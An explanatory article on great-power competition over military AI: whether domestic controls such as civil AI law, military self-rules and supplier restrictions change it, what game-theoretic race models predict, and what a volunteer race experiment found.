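# Great-power military competition over AI and whether domestic controls change it

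## Military AI competition, domestic controls and how to tell whether one affects the other

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or intelligence services use. Its uses include routine work such as logistics and sorting intelligence, as well as target selection and autonomous weapons. The United States, China, Russia and some smaller powers are competing to develop and deploy it. Meanwhile, some governments have adopted limits on AI at home, and some AI companies have restricted what military customers may do with their products. Limits like these, which bind actors inside one state, are called domestic controls.

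It is disputed whether domestic controls affect the competition between states, and no study has measured the whole effect. Evidence on the competition itself is also limited. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kot (2025) found little credible empirical research on AI rivalry between states, because the rivalry is new and still changing.

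### What states compete over

Much of the competition concerns information. A modern force collects more images, signals and reports than its staff can review, and AI can sort them. Decision-support software also proposes what a commander might do next. Kot describes the US strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control as a plan to connect the sensors of all the military services in a single network. Algorithms would pick out targets and recommend a weapon for each.

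Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that he expected AI adoption to be quickest and most dangerous in cyber operations, because logistics do not slow down software as they do ships and tanks. He gave the example of Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet in several variants, each written by hand. Malware that could adapt itself to a defender's countermeasures would be much harder to contain.

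Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. They predate the current interest in AI. Warships have had air defences with an automatic mode since the 1980s, for attacks too fast for a crew to counter, and Kot cites a count of at least 30 countries with air and missile defences of this type. Human pilots were still flying most of the drones over Ukraine remotely when Scharre spoke. Militaries now want swarms of thousands of drones that would coordinate with one another and respond to the enemy without a person steering each one.

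Many of these uses rely on general-purpose models, or foundation models, which are large machine-learning systems that developers train on vast amounts of data and users can adapt to many tasks. Companies such as OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China build them mainly for civilian customers, but the models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, counts dual-use AI among the largest categories of AI that militaries buy, and adds that militaries building their own systems would use the same techniques. A law on civilian AI can therefore affect military AI indirectly, through the models that both sectors share.

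### The security dilemma

States can end up in this competition without wanting war or conquest. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known formulation in 1978. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, later pointed out that the harm comes from the rival's response rather than from its loss of security, which may even deter an attack. The response can leave both sides spending more for the same balance of power, or facing a worse kind of war.

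Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses poison gas in the First World War as one of its cases. German interest in chemical weapons grew partly out of fear of French work on them. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither side gained a significant advantage. For military AI, the corresponding danger is speed. If one state automates its decisions and reacts sooner, its rival has a reason to automate too, even if its commanders distrust the machines. Eventually combat could move faster than political leaders can follow, and they would struggle to limit or end a war. Stock exchanges faced a similar problem when high-speed trading programs contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with automatic halts to trading, but there is no authority above states that could impose a halt on a war.

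The dilemma also affects testing. Every military must choose between a more capable system now and a safer one that is weaker or arrives later. Fear of a rival pushes militaries towards the more capable system. Schedule pressure alone can have the same effect. Under such pressure, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, a US aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Scharre expects competition to make militaries more willing to accept such risks with AI, whose failures are harder to predict.

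Dual-use technology makes this worse, because a state cannot easily tell what its rival's computers are for. Kot adds that this judgement depends on politics as well as engineering, since foreign observers will assume that a civilian capability is available for war if companies are subordinate to the state and civilian industry is closely tied to the armed forces. Kot uses this to explain why the United States moved from blocking sales to particular Chinese military users to restricting advanced chips for the whole country in October 2022. US officials described the restrictions as protection against China's military modernisation, while some outside analysts saw an attempt to stop China's economic rise.

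### Whether the competition is an arms race

Officials and newspapers often speak of an "AI arms race", but Scharre rejects the term for two reasons. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank, and its largest contribution to national power may come from civilian productivity. The second is that military spending on AI is too small a share of defence budgets to drive an arms race. Scharre uses a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by their rivalry. Under this definition, normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. Bloomberg Government had estimated US military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion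 in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

The sums have since grown. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, about 4 percent of a total request of $1.45 trillion. (The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) This percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the $58.5 billion includes command networks and because $46 billion of it is a multi-year investment, largely in computing infrastructure, that depends on a separate $350 billion package. Congress had not passed that package by early December 2026. The House had proposed $60 billion instead, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request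 ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the larger bill appeared to have reached a dead end. Without the $46 billion, $12.5 billion remains, or roughly 1.1 percent of the $1.1 trillion that the department requested through the ordinary annual budget. The share would be higher if it included the other $54 billion that the department listed for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

The total US defence budget has passed Wallace's threshold. It rose by 17 percent between 2025 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation, and the request for 2027 would add another 44 percent. AI accounts for little of this growth. Even if all of the $58.5 billion were new money, it would supply fewer than six of those 44 percentage points. It is also unclear whether rivalry explains the rest. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China,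 Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, but it also cites low stocks of munitions and years of budgets that failed to keep up with inflation. Wallace's definition also requires a second state whose spending is growing just as abnormally.

Scharre's argument still holds for spending, but the case for calling the competition a race is stronger when it rests on behaviour. Romansky accepts that the competition may not be an arms race but observes that the perception of one still affects how states act in negotiations on military AI. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* attributes to states in general the belief that mastery of AI will bring great strategic advantages. That belief is enough to produce such behaviour, whether or not it is correct. For instance, Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* reported that President Trump defended the 2027 request in December by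 pointing to China's military spending and promising that nobody would come close to competing with the United States.

Kot tries to settle the matter by separating two meanings of "arms race." In the narrow sense, it is a competition to have more or better weapons, and Kot agrees with Scharre that neither the United States nor China spends exorbitant sums on AI weapons. In the broad sense, it is an imperfect metaphor for states that push each other to develop and adopt AI because each fears falling behind. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) had already combined the two positions by calling AI a general-purpose technology and predicting many AI arms races instead of one. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, keeps the term and expects AI to reorder the sources of military power.

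Justin Sherman and Jeffrey Ding object even to the broad sense, because researchers and companies in many countries develop AI together, which makes a picture of two national teams misleading. Kot replies that governments increasingly decide what may cross their borders, and the chip controls support this reply. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use a causal diagram without numerical estimates, in which an arms race may start if governments begin to base decisions on their rivals' relative AI power. Each government then has reason to damage its rivals' supply of chips, electricity or skilled workers, as well as to build up its own.

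Scharre and Kot disagree less than their choice of words suggests. Scharre accepts that a security dilemma exists and described to Rodriguez an "adoption competition" won by the military that best learns to use technology available to both sides. Still, Scharre warns that talk of a race may lead other states to take shortcuts on testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the harsher charge that AI technologists use the pretence of an arms race to discard nuclear-era safety thresholds.

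Spending alone is too narrow a measure of the effect of domestic controls, because a control might delay a weapon by two years without changing the budget. A measure of how hard states compete over military AI also has to include procurement, fielded systems, speed of deployment and the safety steps that militaries skip. These can move in different directions. The F-35 fighter, for example, took 25 years from its conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

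### Three kinds of domestic control

Civil AI regulation is law on the development, sale or use of AI outside the armed forces. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. The Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, so it can affect military AI only through dual-use models, shared suppliers or the example it sets.

A military can also set rules for itself. Before joining the think tank, Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. Such rules apply directly to the systems in question, but the ministry that wrote them can usually rewrite them, and they may require less than the public thinks. US officers often say that humans should stay "in the loop" when force is used, but Scharre told Rodriguez that official policy does not require it.

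The third kind, a supplier restriction, is a contract term or usage policy by which an AI company limits how a military customer may use its model. For example, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, set limits on the Pentagon's use of its technology, and the Pentagon contested them. Such a restriction binds only that company's customers, so a ministry that dislikes it can look for another supplier. This is a case of substitution, which means replacing a restricted supplier, place or technology with an unrestricted one.

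Export controls are a borderline case. They bind companies at home, but governments use them to limit what a rival can obtain, so they are part of the competition. Most domestic controls are instead unilateral restraints, limits that a state accepts without a binding promise that its rivals will do the same.

### Four possible effects

A domestic control could affect military rivalry, and the risks that come with it, in four ways.

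- **It lowers rivalry.** Scharre suggests that a state which invests in visible testing sends a costly signal, one that it would hardly send if it did not value safe systems. A rival that believes the signal has less reason to rush its own systems into service.
- **It leaves rivalry unchanged.** The control may exempt the armed forces, or they may find a substitute. The rival may also fail to notice the control, or may have other reasons for its programme.
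- **It intensifies rivalry.** A rival may see a chance to pull ahead and speed up. The restrained state may also try to make up for the limit by spending more elsewhere.
- **It moves the risk.** A company may transfer its tests to a country without the rule, or a foreign supplier may take over the work. This is risk displacement: a fall in risk in the state that adopts a control, accompanied by a rise elsewhere that the control caused.

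The fourth effect can occur together with any of the other three, because it concerns where people face danger, while the others concern how hard states compete. Suppose a state bans trials of armed autonomous vehicles on its territory, and the manufacturer moves the trials to a neighbouring country. The vehicles enter service on the same date and in the same numbers, and the rival changes nothing. The ban has not affected the rivalry, but it has moved the risk from people near the old test site to people near the new one. Researchers who looked only at arsenals would miss this, and those who looked only at accidents in the first country would count the ban as a success.

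The size of the displacement can be expressed as a leakage rate, which is the rise in risk abroad divided by the fall in risk at home, where the control caused both. If a control cuts risk at home by 10 units and causes a rise of 4 units abroad, the leakage rate is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, and total risk falls by 6. In general:

net fall in risk = fall at home × (1 − leakage rate)

At a rate of 1, the control moves risk abroad without reducing the total. Above 1, it increases total risk. If risk fell by 10 units at home but rose by 13 abroad, the rate would be 1.3 and total risk would rise by 3 units. The rate can also be negative, which means that risk falls abroad too. If other states copied the control and their own risk fell by 3 units, total risk would fall by 13.

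Nobody has measured military AI risk in such units. The harms range from a fatal test accident to a small chance of an unintended war, and there is no agreed way to add them together. Scharre notes that for new technologies even the accident rate is unknown before use. Rivals also find it harder to compare software than to count ships. The formula is still useful for checking an argument. Someone who says that a control "only" drives activity abroad is claiming a leakage rate of about 1, which one company's move does not establish. The net figure also does not show who bears the risk. At a leakage rate of 0.4, total risk falls, but some people face 4 additional units of it.

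### Why before-and-after comparison is weak

Comparing rivalry before and after a control is an unreliable test of the control's effect, because rivalry also shapes which controls states adopt. Romansky describes governments that are unwilling to restrict themselves while their rivals remain free to exploit AI fully. If governments regulate mainly where they give up little military advantage, rivalry will tend to change little afterwards, and the comparison will provide almost no evidence about what a stricter control would do. A government might also adopt a testing rule because it is about to field many new systems. The number of systems would then rise after the rule, though the rule did not cause the rise.

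Other events also make it hard to isolate the effect of domestic controls. The AI Act passed during Russia's war in Ukraine, which gave European states reasons to rearm that were unrelated to AI law. The US budget request for 2027 coincided with heavy use of munitions in the war with Iran.

A fair test would compare what happened with what would have happened without the control, but nobody can observe the latter. Researchers can come closer by comparing similar states with and without a control, or by running experiments in which only the rival's restraint varies. They can also use process tracing, which follows a decision through documents and statements to see whether officials in one country knew of a control in another and changed their plans because of it. Kot used process tracing to connect US export controls with American perceptions of Chinese industry. This method can show that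 one thing led to another in a particular case, but Kot cautions that findings from a single case may not apply elsewhere.

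## What formal models predict when one state tightens its safety rules

Since nobody can observe what a rival would have done without a control, some researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They give each state a few options and a payoff for every outcome, then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no state would gain by changing only its own. Because the researchers make up the payoffs, the models cannot measure how strongly a real rival would react to a real law. They can show when one state's restraint gives its rival a reason to slow down or speed up.

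Hardly any of the models contain a law or a military directive, so modellers have to represent a domestic control as a higher level of safety on one side, a slower programme, or a less dangerous technology. These changes affect the rival differently, so the choice between them matters. Most of the models also describe a race to build one very powerful AI system, which is very different from the logistics software and drones that armed forces buy today.

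### The basic race model

Most later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that hits every team.

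A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team loses when its rival wins. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can afford some caution, but only up to the point where the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake. That point is

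leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity

with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues let every team choose its own safety level, but their model can also be applied to a leader whose domestic law fixes the level. With the same lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, if the law requires a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It will do so because a rival's success is worth nothing to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to about 80 percent. If the law instead requires 0.8, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to about 50 percent. The leader loses the race under both laws,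 but the milder law is more dangerous because the second team must give up more safety to beat a leader that has slowed down less.

This result depends on the competitor with the highest score always winning, which is not the case in later models. Still, it shows that a control can make a disaster less likely even when it causes a state to lose its lead.

### Deploying early or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) extends the race over multiple periods. The full text circulated as a preliminary draft, so its numbers may change. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, and each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait to understand it better.

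A state that deploys must also choose a version. The most capable version its knowledge allows gives it the best chance of winning but carries the highest risk of disaster. A version one level lower is weaker but safer, because the state understands it better. A state at level 2 can choose either. A state at level 1 has only its riskiest version, so it must take that risk or wait. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

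The race continues from one period to the next until one state wins or either causes a disaster. The winner receives 0, the loser receives −e, and both receive −1 after a disaster. Since e lies between 0 and 1, both states always prefer losing to a disaster. The model can have several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues report the safest one, so their results describe the best case.

In this model, higher enmity either raises the risk or has no effect. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. Britain would hardly cut corners to get one first, but Russia might.

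A close race between the two states is sometimes, but not always, the most dangerous. Whether it is depends on their enmity multiplied by the chance that an early version of the laggard's AI would settle the race.

- If this product is very small, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If it is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up. Both states then deploy the safer version, so the danger is greater when they are level.
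- If it is large, the laggard gambles on its risky version while it is still behind. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can achieve the same performance with a version that it understands better.

Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases where the safer version carries little risk and the risky version carries a moderate amount. The most dangerous rival in their model is capable enough to have a real chance of winning but too far behind to do so by careful work. The leader may then also take more risks, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

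A control that slows the leader narrows the gap, and the model implies that the result depends on how wide the gap was. Slowing the leader may bring a laggard that was too far behind to try close enough to gamble, or it may allow one that was already gambling to catch up and become more careful. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model to decide how to adjust the gap from outside, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In a related model, *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares technical discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the size of the gap again determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

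### When safer technology increases the risk

Some controls make a technology safer instead of delaying it. A testing standard or a duty to publish safety research might do this. Stafford and colleagues find that such improvements can backfire through risk compensation, in which people take more risks with a technology because it has become safer.

In one calculation, enmity is 0.3, the safer version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, and one state starts ahead. When the risky version carries more than about a 20 percent risk, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the safer version if they draw level. When that risk is below about 17 percent, both states deploy the risky version at every stage. If researchers reduce the risk from 21 to 16 percent, each deployment of the risky version becomes safer, but both states start using it, so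 the overall chance of disaster rises. Further improvements lower the overall chance because both states are already using the risky version and have no riskier one to switch to.

Greater enmity raises these thresholds. Bitter rivals deploy dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. Between moderate rivals, a small safety improvement is more likely to do harm. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers had held back partly because they feared killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A modest gain in reliability could lead governments to field weapons that are still quite unreliable.

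### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a laggard receives 1 if it wins, −2 if it loses and −5 if there is a disaster. If it rushes, it faces a 10 percent risk of disaster and, if none occurs, has a 50 percent chance of winning. If it waits, it faces no risk of disaster but has only a 20 percent chance of winning.

Rushing: 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2)) = −0.95

Waiting: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.40

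Both results are bad for the laggard, but rushing is less bad, so it rushes. The leader then adopts a control that slows its own programme. The table shows how the laggard responds, depending on which of its chances the control improves. The last row adds a safety improvement that halves the risk from rushing.

| Case | Chance of winning by waiting | Chance of winning by rushing | Disaster risk of rushing | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from rushing | Laggard's choice |
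|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 20% | 50% | 10% | −1.40 | −0.95 | Rushes |
| Control helps a patient laggard | 40% | 50% | 10% | −0.80 | −0.95 | Waits |
| Control also helps a hasty laggard | 40% | 60% | 10% | −0.80 | −0.68 | Rushes |
| Control helps a patient laggard, and the technology becomes safer | 40% | 50% | 5% | −0.80 | −0.725 | Rushes |

If the laggard has a 40 percent chance of winning by waiting, it rushes again once its chance of winning by rushing exceeds about 56 percent. The effect of the control therefore depends on a difference of a few percentage points, which no intelligence service could estimate reliably.

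The design of a control could influence whether it improves a rival's chance of catching up, its chance of gaining from an early strike, or both. If the leading state commits to two more years of testing before it fields a system, a patient rival has time to catch up. If the leading state's rules also prevent it from responding quickly to a surprise, a rival that strikes early gains as well. An emergency exception might avoid the second problem, but the rival may then doubt that the control constrains the leading state much.

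Enmity also affects whether the laggard waits. Without a control, the laggard would wait if the harm it suffered from losing were less than about 0.7 instead of 2. Better relations could have the same effect as the control in the second row without slowing the leader.

The example leaves out the leader's own risk of causing a disaster, which the control presumably reduces. The control could therefore lower the total danger even where the laggard rushes with or without it.

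### What a small lead is worth

How much a state gives up by being careful depends on what modellers call decisiveness: how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Each state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. Its chance of winning is

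1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance))

where m is decisiveness. Suppose two equally capable states start with the same precautions, and one of them raises its safety level by 0.1. If m is 1, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 47.5 percent. If m is 10, it falls to 27 percent, and if m is 50, to less than 1 percent. The same rule can thus be nearly free or close to surrender.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous, since every state has more to gain from cutting corners. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. Around 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and it was unclear whether extra effort would bring success closer. Physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates became more precise and a bomb began to look achievable, the United States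 turned to secrecy and vast spending. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

Risk also depends on what rivals know about each other, which a domestic control can change by requiring developers to disclose what their systems can do. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is often safer than knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut more corners when they learn they are close. In one of their calculations, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it.

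Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two Cold War cases, which are too few to test it. In the missile competition of the 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the United States built quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. Information had the opposite effect after the launch of Sputnik in 1957, when public proof that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead led President Eisenhower to speed up a delayed American satellite programme.

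In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice both sides test and field military AI systems. When the loser's precautions also affect the danger, both states invest less in safety, because each receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own care. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that democracies fear disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy. A reckless rival therefore puts pressure on a careful state to weaken its own controls.

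### Whether one state can reduce the danger alone

The models' predictions differ most for the case where one state is careful and the other is not, largely because the models calculate the chance of disaster differently.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A player that is stricter than its rival therefore lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the danger, so it gains by loosening its restrictions until they match. In equilibrium all players have the same restrictions, and the player that most wants to win determines how strict these can be.

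Polborn's model leaves some room for leading by example. It has several equilibria, including one in which nobody has any restrictions. If the players move one after another, only the safest equilibrium remains, because the first player can set a level of restriction that the others will match. That level cannot be stricter than the most reckless player will accept. If the competition is decisive enough, no level of restriction holds, even when every player considers the prize trivial compared with the catastrophe.

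Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also assume that one careless state is enough to endanger both. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most work. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and both suffer a shared loss if either accelerates. Suppose the country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of 10 and the other receives 2, and that a country developing at the normal pace has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6.

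If the shared cost is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is above 1.6, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is careful too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma, and argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be one. Even in a trust dilemma, a country whose rival has accelerated would do better to accelerate too, however large the shared cost, because it bears that cost either way and has only a 30 percent chance of coming first if it stays careful.

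*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the prospect of a larger catastrophe does not lead any player to delay deployment. The risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoffs and cancels out of the comparison that determines when to deploy.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose either to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and develop with maximum safety. Only the winner's choice determines the risk, so a state that pauses and still wins prevents the catastrophe. Each state's choice depends on the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about who will win, and the harm from a catastrophe compared with the value of a safe win.

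The table uses the model's formulas to show how much the gap matters when the winner takes everything and the uncertainty is 0.1. In the second row, the leader is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing.

| Starting position | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | Catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times a safe win | 1.6 to 8.9 times: each state does what it expects the other to do | More than 8.9 times |
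| One state ahead by 0.2 | Less than 1.4 times | 1.4 to 3.6 times: the leader pauses and the laggard races | More than 3.6 times |

When two states are equal, a state must fear catastrophe much more to pause alone than to pause jointly. A state that considers catastrophe five times as bad as a safe win is good would pause if its rival did, but would race if its rival raced. It would pause alone only if that ratio were above 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers this threshold to about 2.2, because racing no longer brings a reliable advantage. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 instead lowers it to about 5.9.

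Where the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard would have raced even without the pause. The pause still makes both countries safer, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 15 to just under 6 percent, but it lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent. A leader that fears catastrophe enough is better off pausing.

Roussel and colleagues also cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that fear of losing control of AI is growing. The model predicts that governments that share this fear will be more willing to pause. But a general who fears a faulty targeting system is worried about something far less serious than the end of civilisation. For most military AI in use today, the harm from failure may be far below these thresholds.

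Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies instead of states, with each company dividing its resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the model also predicts that if one company can convincingly commit itself to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. Among these models, this is the clearest case of one side's restraint reducing the race itself. However, a control that a government can cancel overnight may not be a convincing commitment.

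The models also differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more companies make the race more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues find the same for teams in most cases. In Polborn's earlier model, a race between two competitors is the most dangerous when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, because an additional rival makes it less likely that slightly loosening safety rules will decide the winner. Under that condition, the model implies that a military AI race between the United States and China alone would be the most dangerous form.

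Competition can also make developers wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may hold back so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves. If armed forces behave the same way, a military that is behind might welcome a reckless front-runner, because it would have less to learn from a careful one.

Controls may also be unnecessary. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who can follow safety rules or ignore them and work faster. If ignoring the rules makes developers 50 percent faster and the prize could be won soon, regulation helps only when the risk of a serious setback is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers follow the rules without regulation, and below it, the group gains more from speed than it loses through accidents. The regulation in the model applies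 to every developer, however, so it resembles a treaty more than a domestic control.

### The assumptions behind these results

All the models of countries represent each one as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing re-election may not pursue the country's long-term interest. The assumption is especially problematic for domestic controls, which exist because people inside a state want different things. A parliament may pass a law that the defence ministry dislikes, or a company may refuse work the ministry wants. A rival then has to judge whether the state will follow the control in a crisis. A rival that expects the armed forces to ignore it has no reason to change its own plans.

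Most of the models also assume a single prize, and the race ends when one side wins it. This suits an atomic bomb better than a general-purpose technology that armed forces adopt over decades. With many small prizes, a delay in one system matters less, and decisiveness is probably lower. States can also respond to each other's behaviour over time. In Abraham and colleagues' model of a race with many rounds, mutual caution can last if it benefits states more in each round than mutual acceleration and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Each state then holds back because it expects the other to retaliate if it does not. In Han and colleagues' model of long races, careful developers and those who copy their rival's last move do better than reckless ones over a wide range of conditions. One state's first step towards caution is more likely to succeed in a long race because its rival has time to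 notice and respond.

Another assumption is that safety always reduces speed or power. It often does, but a commander may be unwilling to use a weapon that fails unpredictably, so testing can make a force stronger. Such a control gives the rival no advantage and might even push it to improve its own testing to keep up. Stafford and colleagues accept that the most effective design may sometimes be the safer one in certain respects, but they consider real trade-offs common enough to be worth studying.

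Many of the models assume that a disaster harms both sides equally, but military accidents often kill the soldiers or civilians of the country that made the mistake. Stafford and colleagues tested a version in which only the deploying state suffers, and their main results about the gap and risk compensation still held. In that version, the leader no longer has a reason to deploy early to prevent the laggard's disaster, but each state still takes risks because it fears losing.

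A control can have these effects only if it binds the military programme or something the programme depends on. In the worked example, a civil law that exempts the armed forces leaves the laggard's chances at 20 and 50 percent, and the laggard keeps rushing. The same law might raise those chances if it slowed development of the commercial models that the leader's armed forces buy. It might lower the laggard's chances if companies moved engineers from restricted civilian products to exempt military work.

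## What experiments and simulation games show about responses to a rival's restraint

The models assume that a rival weighs its payoffs correctly, but real people may not. To study how people behave, researchers pay volunteers to race each other on a computer, tell survey respondents about a foreign competitor, or ask people to play the role of governments in simulation games. The computer race comes closest to measuring whether people respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own. The surveys are mostly about a rival that is pushing ahead, and lasting restraint was rare in the simulation games.

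### A race between pairs of volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online participants and told each to act as a company in a technological race. In each round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Participants could see their rival's previous choice and how far each company had advanced.

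The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Each round also paid a little: 1 point each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the Unsafe company and 0.6 for the Safe one. Only a winner, or a company that tied for first place, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

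maximum risk × share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe

The maximum chance of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Under the 60 percent maximum, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20 percent chance.

These rules penalize unconditional caution. The table shows the average earnings, in points, that they imply for a nine-round race (the expected length) with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

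| Participant's moves | Rival always chooses Safe | Rival always chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | 103 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Against a rival that never rushes, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize at a risk of about 7 percent. In the models' terms, the race is extremely decisive because half a step is enough to determine the winner. A state bound by its own law regardless of what its rival does is like a player who always chooses Safe, whereas the participants could respond to an Unsafe move in the next round.

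Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected a participant's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. In a third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10 percent, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, so they apparently distinguished a maximum risk of 10 percent from the higher ones, but not 60 percent from 90.

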